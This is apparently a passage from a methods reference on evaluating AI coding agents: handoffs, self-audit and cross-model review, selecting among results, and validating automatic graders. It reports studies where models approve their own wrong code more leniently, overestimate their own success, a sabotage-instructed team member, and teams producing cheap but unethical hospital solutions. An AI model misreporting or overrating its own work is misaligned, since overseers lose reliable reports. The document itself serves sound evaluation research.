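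Each game allows eight attempts, each worth up to 5 points. The rules fit in a 300-character note, and all the models played well when the designer gave them one. Liu varied what passed from one attempt to the next. The scores are GPT-6.1 Sol's averages over the last four attempts in the ten games where it lost the most through handoffs.

| What carries over | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent plays throughout and keeps its whole history | 4.24 |
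| A new agent each time reads the complete record | 4.29 |
| A new agent reads a 300-character note, whose writer could read the complete record | 3.47 |
| A new agent reads a 300-character note, whose writer had only the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 2.59 points. Replacing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points (4.29 − 3.47), and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 (3.47 − 1.65), or 70% of the total loss. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

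Choosing the ten games with the largest losses probably exaggerates these figures, since some of those games will have had unlucky chains. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points through handoffs, and letting the note's writer read the complete record recovered 0.39 points (61%). For all six models, the chain of eight agents learned less than the single agent. For most of them, the chain finally reached about the same level as the single agent had after four attempts.

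The contents of the notes support Liu's explanation. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also included it 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note added it only 14% of the time. Asking the writers to record evidence or unexplained observations didn't help. Allowing longer notes raised the score from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, presumably because there was room for observations whose meaning was still unclear.

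Counting only completed games would understate the loss for weak models. GPT-5.6 Luna's chains reached the goal in 7% of late attempts and its single agents in 15%. Most attempts failed either way, but the single agents got noticeably further, scoring 2.52 points against the chains' 1.94. The size of the effect in real work is unknown. Programmers usually start with a description of what they want, whereas these players had to discover the goal. Liu has not released the code, so other researchers can't rerun the games.

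For long projects, the practical advice is to store the complete record and write each new summary from it. A harness can store a weak model's trajectory and still leave it out of a strong successor's prompt, so this advice is consistent with the finding that a strong model did better without the weak model's trajectory.

### Designing a handoff test

Suppose an agent is working on the task from the first section, adding two parameters to Jinja's `groupby` filter. It has finished `case_sensitive` and started `reverse`, one test has failed, and a maintainer has told it not to change the existing tests without approval. A researcher who interrupts it there and hands the work to a second agent should record more than whether the second agent's final code passes.

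| When | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Test results on the frozen files | Whether the successor completes work, preserves it or breaks it |
| Before the takeover | Whether the note includes the failed test and the maintainer's prohibition, with who can lift it | A damaged note that a careful successor happens to survive |
| During the takeover | Repeated edits, tests and other operations | Rediscovery, and completed actions that the successor performs again |
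| During the takeover | Tokens and money for both agents and for writing the note | Costs that the handoff moves from one agent to the other |
| After the takeover | Each feature's tests separately, and any change to the existing tests | Partial progress, and success that broke a rule |

Researchers should keep the complete trajectory so they can check whether the note left out something that later mattered. They should also test several handoffs in a row, because damage from repeated summaries can't show up after only one handoff.

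Evaluators should compare a handoff with two solo runs. In one, the predecessor continues without interruption, which shows how much is lost in the handoff. In the other, the successor starts again from the original files, which shows whether the inherited work helped. Another condition would let the successor ask the predecessor questions. None of the five studies included it, so they can't show how much of the loss would disappear if the two agents could talk.

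## Self-audit and checking by another agent

A checking agent receives finished work, unlike the successor in a handoff, and looks for mistakes in it. Suppose an agent has added a `case_sensitive` parameter to Jinja's `groupby` filter but set the default to True instead of False. There are four ways to look for the mistake.

| Check | What happens | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | The agent rereads its work in the same conversation | Only the second look, because the reasoning that led to the mistake is still there |
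| Fresh copy | The same model gets the description and the code in a new conversation | The earlier reasoning is gone |
| Different model | Another model gets the same material | Its knowledge and habits also differ |
| Tests | Any of these reviewers runs the code | A result that doesn't depend on reading the code well |

Any reviewer can run tests, so a comparison of reviewers should give all of them the same tools. The tests must also be correct. If an agent wrongly believes the default should be True, it will write a test that expects True, and the faulty code will pass.

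### A second look as the baseline

If one agent writes and another reviews, the pair might beat a solo agent merely because it goes over the task twice. Letting the solo agent audit its own work, ideally with as many tokens as the reviewer uses, removes most of this advantage. The remaining difference in performance is a better estimate of what the second agent contributes.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. When a model reviewed its own draft, the reviewer was a fresh copy of that model.

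| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's reviews raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, while GPT-5.5's reviews of its own work raised it by 12.9. Using a different reviewer therefore added only 5.2 points, or six tasks. In an exact McNemar test, that difference would be significant only if Claude's reviews succeeded on six tasks where self-review failed and there were no tasks where the reverse happened. Claude working alone also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost. A user who can choose either model should therefore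 also compare the pair with the better model working alone.

Some of the fixes had little to do with programming. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the program. The researchers don't report how many fixes were like this.

GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts did harm, partly because only 10 drafts were wrong and 106 were already right. A reviewer that fixed all 10 wrong drafts would still make no net improvement if it also broke 10 of the right ones. GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a working solution with one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it always asked for a complete program and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

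*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case with models small enough to run locally. On 164 short programming problems, a second call for self-refinement fixed 4 solutions and broke 51, which lowered the success rate from 95.1% to 66.5%. A rule that skipped the second call when the model was confident restored the original rate, but it skipped the call on 163 of the 164 problems.

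In a wider comparison, *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) also found that pairs of models did worse on average than the stronger model alone in almost every case, across all domains and whichever model reviewed. The one exception was a tie when weaker models reviewed stronger ones on knowledge questions. Review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the stronger model alone, or 2.0 to 2.2 times as many if a token written counts as four tokens read. Results were worst on code, where stronger reviewers raised the writer's score by only 2.7 points and no weaker reviewer raised it at all.

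### What an approval is worth

Some reviewers don't rewrite anything and only approve or reject. Let p be the share of results that are right, a the share of right results that the auditor approves, and w the share of wrong results that it approves. The share of approved results that are right is

V = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·w).

Suppose 56 of 100 results are correct, as in GPT-5.5's solo runs on CooperBench, and the auditor approves 95% of the correct results and 70% of the incorrect ones. On average, it then approves 53.2 correct and 30.8 incorrect results, so 63% of the approved results are correct. If it approved only 50% of the incorrect ones, 71% of the approved results would be correct.

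The approval rate for wrong results, w, affects V so much because it can vary more than a. Raising a from 95% to 100% in the first example would increase V by only about 1 point. If a and w are equal, approval carries no information, and V stays at 56%.

The auditor's rejections are more informative here than its approvals. In the first example it rejects 16 results, of which about 13 are wrong. A developer could therefore use this auditor to find results to recheck, but shouldn't assume that the results it approves are correct.

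*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls V − p the verifier gain. It is 7 points in the first example and 15 in the second. The paper uses it to predict the benefit of having a model retry until the verifier accepts an answer. In tests with 144 combinations of models, the prediction matched the actual gains well for up to ten attempts. The verifier's accuracy is a worse guide, because a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate when 90% of answers are right, yet it adds nothing.

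#### Approval rates for current coding agents

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often ten current models approve right and wrong code. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model's work on open-source projects and matched each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one, and could write and run tests. The last column applies the formula to five of the models, again assuming that 56% of results are right.

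| Reviewer | Wrong code approved | Right code rejected | Approved code that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 57% |

Even the best reviewer's approval raises the chance that the code is correct by only 4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra approves much less incorrect code than the other reviewers, but it rejects correct code almost as often as incorrect code, so its approval is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

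The wrong implementations were hard to catch because the agents that wrote them had already had the chance to test them and had submitted them as finished. Some had broken a feature from an earlier request, which would be hard to notice from the current specification alone. These rates therefore show how much a reviewer adds after an agent has checked its own work. Reviewers would probably find more mistakes in unchecked drafts, as they did in GPT-5.5's competition programs.

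Running tests helped surprisingly little. Reviewers ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews, but the wrong implementation failed and its correct twin passed in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and correct code by the projects' human developers passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. The models may have misread the specification or tested details that it left open.

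### Why models miss their own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running code. Reasoning models have since learned to check themselves as they work, often with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

When a reasoning model checks its own answer, it seldom changes it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the text after the first complete answer mostly repeated or justified it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checks after an initial answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

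Lu and colleagues likewise found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers in a separate step. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases that indicate checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This explanation may still hold even though *First Try Matters* found that checks after the first complete answer rarely change it, and so can't have removed many errors. The phrase count also includes checks made before that answer, which may be where the useful corrections happen.

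#### The same error under another name

A model may also fail to correct an error simply because the error appears in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own answer. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when it is the user's).

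If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error and in 28% when the model made it, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average for 14 models without special reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't begin to do so without the added word.

This suggests that a fresh copy should do better than a self-audit, because it receives the draft as someone else's text. But the benefit is probably much smaller for real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui also didn't ask the model to check its answer in the main experiment, so an agent explicitly asked to audit itself may have less of a blind spot.

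#### Preference for one's own work

Models also tend to rate their own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents with true success rates of 22% to 35% overestimated their chances of success both before and after the work.

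A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. Models were most likely to prefer their own wrong answers on tasks they were bad at, where a self-audit would be most useful. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem.

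In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT reviewers approved 68% to 82% of their own incorrect code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' incorrect code. They also rejected much less of their own correct code (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61%). They were more lenient with their own code, but about equally bad at telling correct code from incorrect code, whoever wrote it. Since they didn't know who had written the code, a likely reason for the leniency is that a model interprets an ambiguous specification the same way when writing code and when reviewing it.

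### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options using the same number of review calls for each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

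Much of the mixed pair's gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from two different models complementing each other. A single review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews together. The mixed pair scored only 4.1 points higher than two reviews by GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +10.3.

The scoring software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings because most of Claude's reviews in this comparison were in English, and the software partly matched their words against Korean descriptions. Song could not verify Claude's review records against the original output. Equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal compute, and most of the token counts are missing.

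The same data offer little support for starting a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reported that fresh reviews beat reviews in the original conversation. After Song excluded a run of uncertain origin, the F1 scores were 28.6% for fresh reviews and 27.1% for reviews in the original conversation, not a significant difference. A repeated review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh one. If an agent has already audited its work once, asking it again in the same conversation seems a poor use of the budget.

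Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence for using a different model. Across nine sets of puzzles and questions, gains were largest with verifiers from another model family, smaller with verifiers from the same family, and smallest with self-verification. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A verifier can easily check a finished Sudoku without solving the puzzle itself, but it usually needs to know a fact already in order to check it.

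A more capable reviewer may help mainly by better identifying which solutions to reject. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gave different reviewers the same solution and let its author revise it once after a rejection. A reviewer's capability affected which solutions it rejected but not how well its criticism led to repairs.

### New evidence

A model can also find errors in its own work without another model's help. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives four reasons why this may succeed. The model can compare several attempts that disagree, focus on one claim at a time, look up or recalculate something, or follow a checklist that people compiled from earlier failures.

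To test the value of new evidence directly, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same project and checked each result with hidden tests. Agents that weren't told about a failure repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. Agents that received a single message that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the code, repaired 28% to 60%. Restarting on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra attempt.

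More specific information worked even better. Telling GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of "verification failed". After eight rounds of only that message, more than 40% of the failures were still unrepaired.

These messages came from reliable hidden tests, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't have. The researchers also rejected correct submissions at random to see what false alarms would do. Rejecting one in ten lowered project completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the gain. The GPT reviewers in the approval experiment rejected between 41% and 58% of correct code, which is close to that level. A strict reviewer that can't tell correct code from incorrect code would be a poor substitute for the tests.

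A second agent is most likely to improve on a self-audit when it has evidence the first agent lacks, such as reliable test results or the user's account of what went wrong. The comparison is fair only if the solo agent gets the same evidence before its self-audit.

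## Selecting among finished results

Two agents can each do a whole task without exchanging messages, and a selector can then keep one result. This uses about as much compute as a pair and requires no cooperation, so a paired run should have to beat it. In CooperBench's rerun, the lead and member together typically worked for about 6½ minutes, while two solo runs would take about 7 minutes 40 seconds on a busier machine. CooperBench has no token counts for these runs, so the exact amount of compute they used is unknown.

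### Perfect selectors and real ones

A perfect selector picks a correct result whenever there is one. Researchers usually simulate it with the benchmark's hidden tests. Khatua and colleagues hid the CooperBench tests and reference solutions from the agents, and a developer who wants a new feature has no such tests either. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the success rate with a perfect selector minus the rate with the selector actually used.

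Real selectors mostly rely on tests, votes or a judging model. The tests may come with the task, or a model may write them. A vote keeps the most common answer and needs at least three results, because two different answers always tie. Voting is easy with short answers but harder with code, since equivalent patches rarely match character for character. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), ByteDance's MarsCode Agent therefore converts patches to a standard form before a model votes on them. Another system, Codev, checks each attempt's patch with tests from the other attempts.

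### How good must the selector be?

If both results are right, the selector can't go wrong, and if both are wrong, it can't help. It matters only on discordant tasks, where exactly one of the two runs succeeds. Let s be the share of these tasks on which it picks the right result. The success rate is then

P(both right) + P(discordant) × s.

Let p be the success rate of a single run and d the share of discordant tasks. A single run succeeds on every task that both runs get right and, on average, on half of the discordant ones, so P(both right) = p − d/2. The success rate becomes

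p + d × (s − ½).

A coin toss (s = ½) gains nothing, and a perfect selector gains d/2. To match a team with success rate t, the selector needs

s = ½ + (t − p) / d.

In CooperBench's rerun, the solo agent succeeded on 55.5% of tasks, and the lead and member together succeeded on 61.3%. The table shows the formula applied to these two rates. The calculations are this reference's own, and the discordant shares are assumptions.

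| Discordant tasks | Both right | With a perfect selector | s needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (independent runs) | 30.8% | 80.2% | 62% |
| 30% | 40.5% | 70.5% | 69% |
| 20% | 45.5% | 65.5% | 79% |
| 11.6% | 49.7% | 61.3% | 100% |

If every task were equally hard, as in the first row, 2 × 0.555 × 0.445 = 49.4% of tasks would be discordant. But agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, GPT-5.5 passed one task about model serving in all five runs and failed one about installing Windows 3.11 in all five. If q is the chance of success on a given task, the discordant share is 2p(1 − p) − 2Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance of q across tasks. Two runs therefore disagree less often when the tasks differ more in difficulty.

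The rerun had only one solo run per task, so its discordant share is unknown, but Terminal-Bench runs give some idea of what is plausible. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs per task, with both passes and failures on 36 of 89 tasks. Two runs drawn at random from one of those 36 tasks disagree 40% of the time if the five runs split 4–1, and 60% if they split 3–2. Between 16% and 24% of all 89 tasks would therefore be discordant. CooperBench's share may be higher, since its tasks leave more room for failure. A second solo run on the 652 tasks would measure it.

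The target is also uncertain. Counting the team's missing runs as failures lowers its success rate to 59.8%. The selector then needs only 59% if runs are independent, or 64% if 30% of tasks are discordant.

### How often do real selectors choose correctly?

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified eight times. Their selector first discards any patch that gets no support in five separate judgments. It then compares the remaining patches in pairs and keeps the one with the most wins. A patch wins a comparison only if the model picks it in both orders of presentation, so it can't win just by being shown first.

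*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compared several selectors on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with each selector choosing among five programs per problem. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible gain each selector achieved.

| Results and selector | One result | After selection | Perfect selector | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 nano: judging model | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
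| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B: judging model | about 63% | 67.0% | 79.2% | 24% |
| The same, with access to the repository | about 63% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench: judging model | 72.3% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench: tests written by a model | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench: public tests | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 69% |

(The figure of about 63% follows from the published gains.)

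Public tests agreed with the official verdict on 93% of the programs, compared with 53% for tests written by a model. Hu warns that the public tests are close to a partial answer key, so a developer without such tests shouldn't expect the same gain.

The judging model and the model-written tests achieved similar gains, but the tests made far fewer harmful replacements. Hu counts how often each selector replaces a wrong first program with a right one, and how often it does the reverse. The judging model fixed 199 cases and broke 98, while the tests fixed 80 and broke 2. The tests broke fewer cases partly because they often gave no usable result, in which case the selector kept the first program.

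When the results hardly differ, selecting among them gains little, and even a low rate of replacing right answers with wrong ones outweighs the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, all five answers were the same in 88% of cases, and a perfect selector would have gained only 3 points. The judging model corrected 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones, and a majority vote also scored below the first answer. Votes can fail even with many answers, because a common mistake can outnumber the right answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) found that, on the number puzzle Countdown, a vote over 32 answers chose wrongly in 24.7% of the cases that contained both right and wrong answers.

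#### From eight results to two

A selector with eight results often has several right ones to choose from, so these gains can't simply be applied to two solo runs. The accuracy of a single comparison between a right and a wrong patch is a closer estimate of s. For the Qwen patches, Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured this accuracy at 54% without access to the repository and 59% with it. Both are below the 62% a selector would need for two independent solo runs to match CooperBench's team.

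The approval rates from Cuadron and Gupta's experiment give a similar answer. Let a and w again be the shares of right and wrong results that a reviewer approves, and suppose that its two verdicts are independent. If the selector takes the only approved result when there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin, then

s = a(1 − w) + ½[aw + (1 − a)(1 − w)] = ½ + (a − w)/2.

Claude Opus 5.5 approved 92.2% of correct code and 77.0% of incorrect code, so s would be 57.6%. For GPT-6 Astra, s would be 50.6%, barely better than a coin toss. Comparing two results side by side may work better than approving each separately, because the reviewer can focus on the differences.

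This evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that two solo runs with a judging model would do slightly worse than the team. The selector for GPT-5.4 nano achieved 78% of the possible gain with eight runs. If a selector did as well with two, s would be 89%, and two solo runs would beat the team even if only 20% of tasks were discordant.

A selector's accuracy may also change when a developer switches to another agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined patches from 35 agent configurations on 250 SWE-bench issues. It found that judging models wrongly accepted failed patches more often when few other agents had solved the issue. On the same issue, they accepted failed patches more often from agents with higher overall success rates. A team that replaces its agent with a better one should therefore measure its selector's accuracy again.

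#### Checks that run the work

Sun, Chen and colleagues built a selector that checks the agent's finished files instead of relying on the agent's own account of its work. One model derives the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's answer. Other models design checks, run them on the files and review the evidence, and ordinary software combines the outcomes into a verdict. In the 36 sets of Terminal-Bench runs with both passes and failures, this selector got credit for 30, while a selector that used the same model to score written records got credit for 24.

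Both figures come from lenient scoring, which gave a selector credit if any of the results it tied for first was right. A selector that ranked all five results equally would have scored 36 out of 36. A real user needs one result, so a fairer score would give only partial credit for ties. The checks are also slow. When the researchers used them while an agent was still working, the run took about ten times as long.

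The same experiment shows why a "perfect" selector is only as good as its tests. One task asked for fast code to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and an agent's solution passed the official tests. In the checks, however, the solution broke the condition stated in the task on a small matrix with very large and very small entries. A selector based on the official tests, which used just one matrix of each size, would have accepted the faulty program.

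Selecting by too narrow a criterion can also favour harmful work. Infobae reports that in Shen and colleagues' comparison of teams and single agents, repeated team runs produced both the most effective and the least ethical solutions. Nearly all the cheapest solutions to the hospital task came from teams, and these missed the most cases of sepsis. Keeping the cheapest of many team runs would make the problem worse.

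### Groups that don't follow their best member

A group can also select an answer itself, by discussing several and adopting the best one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this by giving teams of four agents exercises from research on human groups. In one exercise, the team has crashed on the moon and must rank 15 items by survival value. Only one agent knew how useful each item was. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the result.

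The error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that of the expert working alone.

| Exercise | Team doesn't know who the expert is | Team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert helped noticeably only in the third exercise, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the transcripts, the agents often appeared to average the expert's view with everyone else's. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low in the ranking, and another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams made larger errors when they compromised more and smaller ones when they deferred to the expert. Larger teams also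 fell further behind the expert, with the gap widening from two to four to eight agents.

Compromise did help protect the team against a hostile member. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the others' views diluted its influence too, and the team's results were barely worse. An agent that always followed a self-declared expert would be easier to mislead.

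These exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of questions. Teams that didn't know who the expert was lost up to 41.1% compared with a perfect selector, which picks the right agent for each question. The abstract mistakenly reports this figure for teams that did know. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, a perfect selector would score 47.5%. Teams scored 28% without knowing the expert and 36% when they knew, compared with 29% for the best single model.

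Teams told which agent was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, by 1.5 to 8 points, though each test had only 100 questions. But the researchers used the answer key to name the best agent for each question, so a team could have matched the perfect selector by copying that agent's answer. The drop from 47.5% to 36% is therefore the better evidence that discussion can keep a team from using a correct hint.

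### When the experimenter picks the winner

Researchers also select among finished results when they try several pairings, prompts or random seeds and report only the best. Suppose ten mixed pairs of models each attempt 100 tasks, and every pair has a true success rate of 50%. Each score then has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 58%. A solo agent with the same true rate and only one run would appear to trail the best pair by 8 points. (Using the same tasks for every pair makes the scores more alike and reduces this bias somewhat.)

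The simplest protection is to choose the main comparison before seeing any results. Pappu and colleagues fixed their teams before seeing results. Hu registered predictions in advance and reported the one that failed, a prediction that model-written tests would beat models acting as judges.

Researchers who need to search for a good prompt or pairing can do so on one set of tasks and test the winner on another. In CooperBench's rerun, removing the protocol looked like the best variant on 50 tasks, but its advantage nearly disappeared on the full benchmark. At the very least, researchers should run the winner again, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) did with the agents that ranked best at the end of its search. The solo agent should get an equal search, so if the pair's prompt was the best of ten, the solo agent's should be too.

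Choosing which tasks count can also change the result. *Relic* (2026), which presents a two-agent coding system, excludes CooperBench tasks it considers broken and rescores all the systems on the remaining 469. Success rates rise from 62% to 74% for the lead and member without the protocol and from 51% to 59% for the peers, widening the gap from 11 to 15 points. Excluding the same tasks for every system is fairer than choosing exclusions separately. However, if these are the May runs, the exclusions removed more than 50 passes from each of the two systems, so agents had passed some of the supposedly broken tasks. People who don't know which systems passed which tasks should decide what to exclude.

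Publishing every run lets readers see how much selection took place. The leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, another benchmark for agents, lists the number of runs for each agent, the lowest and highest scores if there were several runs, and whether the organisers reproduced the result. Researchers studying paired agents could report the same information for every pairing and speaking order they tried.

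## Human review

In these evaluations, people check whether an automatic grader labels runs correctly, judge work that no test can score, and attempt the tasks themselves so that researchers can compare agents with humans. A study can do one of these jobs well and barely do another.

### Checking the automatic grader

*The Collaboration Gap* checked its maze-run grader, GPT-4.1, mainly against other models. GPT-4.1 graded a sample of runs three times, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded the same runs once. The table shows agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

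| Runs | GPT-4.1, three times | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Paired | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The graders agreed less on paired runs than on solo runs, probably because working out from a conversation which moves both agents accepted is harder than copying a solo agent's list of coordinates. Most of the disagreements were over runs that GPT-4.1 had counted as successes. At least one of the other two models disagreed with it on 29% of those paired runs, but on only 5% of the paired runs it had counted as failures. Using a majority vote among the three models changed the average weighted outcome by only about 0.01.

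Three models can agree and all be wrong, so a person still has to read some of the runs. The researchers did many checks by hand but published no rate of agreement between people and the grader. The three models' weighted outcomes agreed least for GPT-5, whose recorded failures were the grading errors mentioned earlier. Disagreement between models is an easy way to choose runs for a person to read, but the person should also read a few where the models agree.

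Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to assign each failed CooperBench run one of ten visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question. Human experts independently labelled 50 random runs using the same written definitions, and chose the same label as GPT-5 in 48 of them (96%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 99%). This is good evidence for GPT-5's labels on the common symptoms but weak evidence on the rare ones, because 50 runs spread over ten symptoms leave an average of only five for each.

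#### Weighted kappa

The largest of these checks comes from *CoEvoke* (2026), a dataset of recorded teamwork covered in the next section. Five experts gave 240 ratings of 160 trajectories, and the researchers compared the ratings with a model's labels. The model gave the same grade for collaboration quality, from A to D, as the experts in 201 of the 240 ratings (83.8%). It agreed with them on whether the messages disclosed private reference material in 218 (90.8%).

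The disclosure labels look more reliable, but their kappa is lower, at 0.688. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raw agreement of 90.8% and a kappa of 0.688 imply a chance agreement of about 71%. Most trajectories contain no disclosure, so two graders who nearly always answer "no disclosure" will agree most of the time, even if neither can recognise a disclosure.

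For grades, it also matters how far apart two graders are, since A against B is a smaller disagreement than A against D. Linearly weighted kappa takes this into account by counting the steps between grades:

κ_w = 1 − (average distance between the two grades) / (average distance expected by chance).

Suppose two graders use all four grades equally often and disagree on 16 of 100 trajectories. By chance, their grades would be 1.25 steps apart on average. Weighted kappa is 0.87 if every disagreement is one step (an average distance of 0.16) and 0.62 if every disagreement is A against D (an average distance of 0.48). Ordinary kappa is 0.79 in both cases. The figure for the collaboration grade in *CoEvoke* is 0.779.

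The researchers deliberately picked some of the 160 trajectories, so the 83.8% agreement rate isn't an estimate for a typical trajectory. Picking cases was sensible because about 93% of the whole dataset earned an A. On a random sample, a grader that gave everything an A would be right about 93% of the time and have a kappa of 0. A more serious problem is that the published agreement table doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other. A model that matches experts 84% of the time is about as good as an expert if two experts agree only 80% of the time, but clearly worse if they agree 98% of the time.

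### Agreeing on what happened and on why

Two readers can easily agree that an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Their agreement doesn't establish that the pair failed because of the silence, since the transcript doesn't show whether the pair would have succeeded if the other agent had answered.

Khatua and colleagues checked agreement on symptoms but published no agreement figure for causes, which they had assigned by hand in 50 failed runs. With so few runs, sampling error alone makes even the order of the causes uncertain. Expectation failures were the most common cause at 42% (95% interval about 29% to 56%), and communication failures were the least common at 26% (about 16% to 40%).

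The labels also cover only failed runs. If successful pairs leave just as many questions unanswered, then unanswered questions explain little about the failures. A symptom can also result from trouble that began earlier. Runs without merge conflicts had about two plans for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3, and the researchers suggest that agents ask more questions when they are already struggling.

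A better test would rerun the failure with one thing changed. A researcher could stop the run just after the unanswered question, then continue it 20 times unchanged and 20 times with a sensible answer inserted. If 3 of the unchanged continuations succeed and 11 of those with the answer do, the missing answer mattered in that run. According to *CoEvoke*, a debugging method called DoVer already tests explanations of agents' failures by rerunning the failures.

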